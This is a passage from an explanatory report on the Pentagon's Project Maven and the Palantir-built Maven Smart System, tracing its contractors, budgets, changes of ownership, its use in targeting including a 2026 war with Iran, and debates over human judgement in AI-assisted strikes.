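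To raise the algorithms' scores, the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms on them. On Bateman and Manson's podcast, Manson said that some of this retraining happened overnight. The scores began to recover, but she told The Wire China that the whole effort took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

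In 2023 the Americans tried to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan by collecting images of Chinese ships. They eventually had an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but it was still less accurate than anyone wanted. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

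## What became of the team and its mission

The team had no AI experts of its own at the start, so it depended on companies for its algorithms. Google, the best known of them, pulled out in 2018.

### Google's contract and the petition

Cukor had wanted Google from the start. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor tried two of the company's research groups, getting no reply from DeepMind and having no success with Google Brain, before ending up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. He hoped Google Cloud would supply algorithms for drone video and a sort of Google Earth for war, a digital map showing the algorithms' findings alongside other intelligence.

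The technology site Gizmodo made Google's role public in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract. Brody and Nix (2018) report in *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan* that the employees cited Google's history of avoiding military work and their worries about autonomous weapons. Nearly a dozen people had resigned by May, according to C4ISRNet, a defence technology news site. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to harm people and surveillance that violates international norms.

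It is unclear how much the project lost. *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* (Simonite, 2018) cites two people familiar with the project who said another company had built the systems in use on drone missions overseas. Google had built its Maven software on TensorFlow, a free, open-source library that the Pentagon could keep using without Google.

Work, by then out of government, said he was "alarmed". He agreed that Maven might end with American forces "taking a shot", but said that it "could easily save lives", perhaps of 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. The employees, he said, had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". He seems to have meant that people who refuse to help share the blame for deaths their work could have prevented. This is looser than the term's meaning in economics, which is taking more risk because somebody else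 will bear the consequences. He also thought the employees inconsistent, because he had not seen any of them object to Google's AI centre in China, whose work he said would end up with the Chinese military.

The number 500 was an illustration, not an estimate. An employee could accept that the software would save lives and still refuse to build it, because Google would have little say in how the military used it afterwards. But Work did concede one of the protesters' factual points, that Maven had something to do with targeting, which the public line had denied.

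Manson says Google dropped its objection to weapons work in 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Google among the companies that have since agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Palantir builds the interface

When Google left, Cukor called Palantir, a data-analysis company he knew well. In 2011 he had helped bring its software to American forces in Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. Lawfare, a national security site, reports that the software combined data from different sources and showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

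Cukor wanted Palantir to build the display that would combine all the intelligence feeds. The company was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as show it. It then spent about six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. The pilot became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He spent hours at its offices on Friday nights, and Manson thinks he always expected it to win. He disputes the accusation, and she understands that no complaint against him was upheld.

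In the memo, Work had told the team to put its algorithms into existing programs of record, which left analysts with the interfaces they already had. Palantir's new platform went further by giving them a new interface. In 2017 Allen had put the cost of the whole project at about $70 million. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Palantir's software in May 2024, worth up to $480 million, and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

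In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic that resembled the one with Google. Anthropic supplied the Maven Smart System's language models, and its model Claude was the first from a leading AI company to run on classified networks. The company refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use" and insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Google had been able to let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which obliges the Pentagon's other suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic went to court.

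### Budgets and a series of owners

Simonite reported that the project's funding roughly doubled in 2018, to $131 million. In February 2019 the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave the team its own budget line and requested $221 million for research and development in fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. It expected to need only about $45 million for fiscal 2021, but according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the Pentagon requested $250 million for that year, and negotiators from both houses of Congress agreed.

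The last increase may only reflect a difference in which accounts were counted. The 2020 request also included about $29 million for operations and procurement, which brings that year's total to roughly $250 million as well. If the 2021 figure covers the same accounts, funding had levelled off.

Work had deferred the choice of a permanent home for Maven, and settling it took most of a decade. In June 2018 the Pentagon announced a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center for the whole department, with Shanahan as its first director, and C4ISRNet reported that the center would take over Maven. The intelligence office was still running Maven when the Biden administration broke up the project in 2022, so the transfer evidently did not happen as planned.

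Five years after Work ordered the team to consolidate AI projects across defence intelligence, three offices shared the team's own project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures and maps, took the work on imagery, including the computer vision models. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took the text-based functions and paid for the Maven Smart System's licences. According to DefenseScoop, another defence news site, the Pentagon had formed the CDAO by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with several other bodies. Some duties stayed with the intelligence office.

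Congress slowed the transfer of Maven's work to the CDAO. It had not passed a full budget for fiscal 2023 on time, and its stopgap law kept spending flat and blocked money for new moves of this kind. In *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022), the CDAO's deputy head calls this the only thing holding up the transfer.

### Two programs of record

Reports in both 2023 and 2026 said that Maven had become a program of record. Both have a basis, because "Maven" can mean either the government's programme, which includes the algorithms that find objects in imagery, or the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays those detections among many other feeds. The NGA's part of the programme became a program of record in 2023. In 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the platform across the whole department.

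Feinberg, who held Work's old post, gave the order in a memo dated 9 March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes much of it. CJADC2 stands for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders across the services. The plan is close to the "battle network" that Work described in 2017.

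| | Work, April 2017 | Feinberg, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Field software to analyse drone video; consolidate AI projects in defence intelligence | Make the Maven Smart System a department-wide program of record; plan the wider command network |
| Owner | A new team, overseen by the intelligence under secretary and reporting to Work | The CDAO, an existing office |
| Deadline | None for fielding; 90-day sprints and monthly updates | Oversight to move within 30 days; program of record by the end of September 2026 |
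| Funding | Not mentioned | A dedicated line in the defence budget |

Work wanted the new project to move quickly, so he wrote two pages and left most of the details to the team. Feinberg wanted to make a successful system permanent. His four pages contain almost two dozen specific directions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), including one that moves all the platform's contracts to an existing Army agreement. But he let the under secretary for research and engineering change the timetable if any step would hurt delivery to users.

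The program's funding is also on a larger scale. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports a request of more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to the platform. CSIS gives a figure of $2.3 billion, but that includes the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies Maven at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the new status signals to the services that they must now organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected. But she thinks the system grew so fast because it had so little structure, and she wonders whether the new arrangement will "squash the innovation". A former senior defence official worried that if Palantir's product becomes the platform on which all the others depend, the Pentagon could be tied to the company for a decade.

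### Who runs it now

The CDAO originally reported directly to the deputy secretary, as Work's team had, but in August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering office (CDAO, 2025). On 18 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Soldier Systems Daily, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

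The Super Intelligence Office runs the Maven Smart System, but it is uncertain who runs it within that office. The Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as programme director by August. An anonymous source told Vincent (2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*) that she no longer held the job, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did. The office's website now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met Feinberg's September deadline. In late November Vincent still described program-of-record status as something the leadership had ordered. The NGA probably still makes the computer vision models, since Manson read the memo as leaving the agency's part of Maven unchanged.

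### From video analysis to targeting

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the founders' interest in targeting became a working system, largely through the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the team, which was consistent with the memo. But Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence with operations, and he found willing partners in the corps: General Michael "Erik" Kurilla and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer.

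They developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised the whole sequence of an attack. They searched for possible targets, identified and located them, narrowed the list to those they could lawfully attack, ranked these, assigned them to units and fired. The exercises began with simulations and ended with soldiers firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers attended, so soldiers could tell them directly when a change in the weather made an algorithm worse. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, the same length as the sprints in Work's memo.

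Kurilla judged the project more by how efficiently the corps could find and engage targets than by whether the software had met its development milestones. According to Probasco, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, this compares an exercise with a war, and it gives little information about how often either group chose the wrong target.

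Users now run an attack through the platform roughly as follows. Computer vision draws a yellow box around something in a satellite or drone picture. A user selects it and marks it as a target, and the software proposes aircraft or weapons that could hit it, comparing how long each would take, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The user picks one, sends the order and watches the result on the same screen. CSIS, drawing on Manson's book, says the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources of data in 2024.

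Work ordered only the first of these steps, but he wrote in his opening lines that he hoped to use AI more effectively "across operations", which the founders could cite as some support for the others.

The computer vision struggled in Ukraine in 2022, but the platform also took in social media posts. It registered when people posted pictures of missile explosions, and the Americans used posts to judge whether local opinion was turning towards Russia. That helped them advise Ukraine on where to send limited troops and ammunition.

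### The war with Iran

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. Central Command said it hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says the system helped and that this was ten times the rate possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier rate.

In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that the system and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He said they had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but later in the statement he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These may be different steps, since software can process a detection in seconds while people still need hours to agree on what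 to attack. In September he said the strikes had taken place over 38 days, which is about 340 targets a day.

It is not known how much of this was due to AI. A large air force can hit thousands of targets that people picked before a war began, and Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Central Command has confirmed that it used a variety of AI tools and that they sped up some processes, but it has not named the Maven Smart System. Manson separately established that the system was used, and says this involved both computer vision and Claude. Stanley credits the system by name, but he runs the office responsible for it and was speaking to the lawmakers who oversee that office's work. The published totals do not separate targets that software found from those already on a list, and they come with no error rate. One former senior defence official, who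 told DefenseScoop that AI "isn't" running the war, thought Stanley's public demonstration of the system in March had misled people into believing it was.

Critics worry about how this speed affects human judgement. Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that United Nations expert panels have warned about AI targeting without human intervention, partly because the software can absorb biases from its training data. Palantir replies that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. American commanders likewise say there will always be a "human in the loop".

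Manson points out that Pentagon policy requires something weaker, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which could mean supervision. When she studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision cycle where people had a role. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. She has heard the argument that the system could even improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and investigators could trace what happened. That will help only if the military investigates its mistakes and is open about what it finds.

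The final approval also means less if the person giving it has very little time. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if two people had to check each one. Some dismissals would be easy, but it would often be hard to decide whether a building still has civilians in it.

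Finding targets faster does not guarantee better results in war. In April 2026, Manson cited a remark by Jim Mattis, Secretary of Defense when Work signed the memo, that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. By then, the United States had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran without achieving its declared aims.

### Autumn 2026

The war brought in many new users. James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, said in September that the Maven Smart System had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These are probably account holders, not daily users. In his May statement, Stanley mentioned hundreds of people working in the system at the same time and asked how to extend such tools to the department's more than three million personnel.

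Many of Maven's newer uses do not involve drone video or targets. Stanley says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its uses, and reports Stanley's view that the Iran war had shown a need to track munitions better. At the conference where Mazol spoke, Stanley said the department was already "really good" at tactical uses. He now wants to trace supplies back through procurement to the manufacturers, so that the military can prepare for wars lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.
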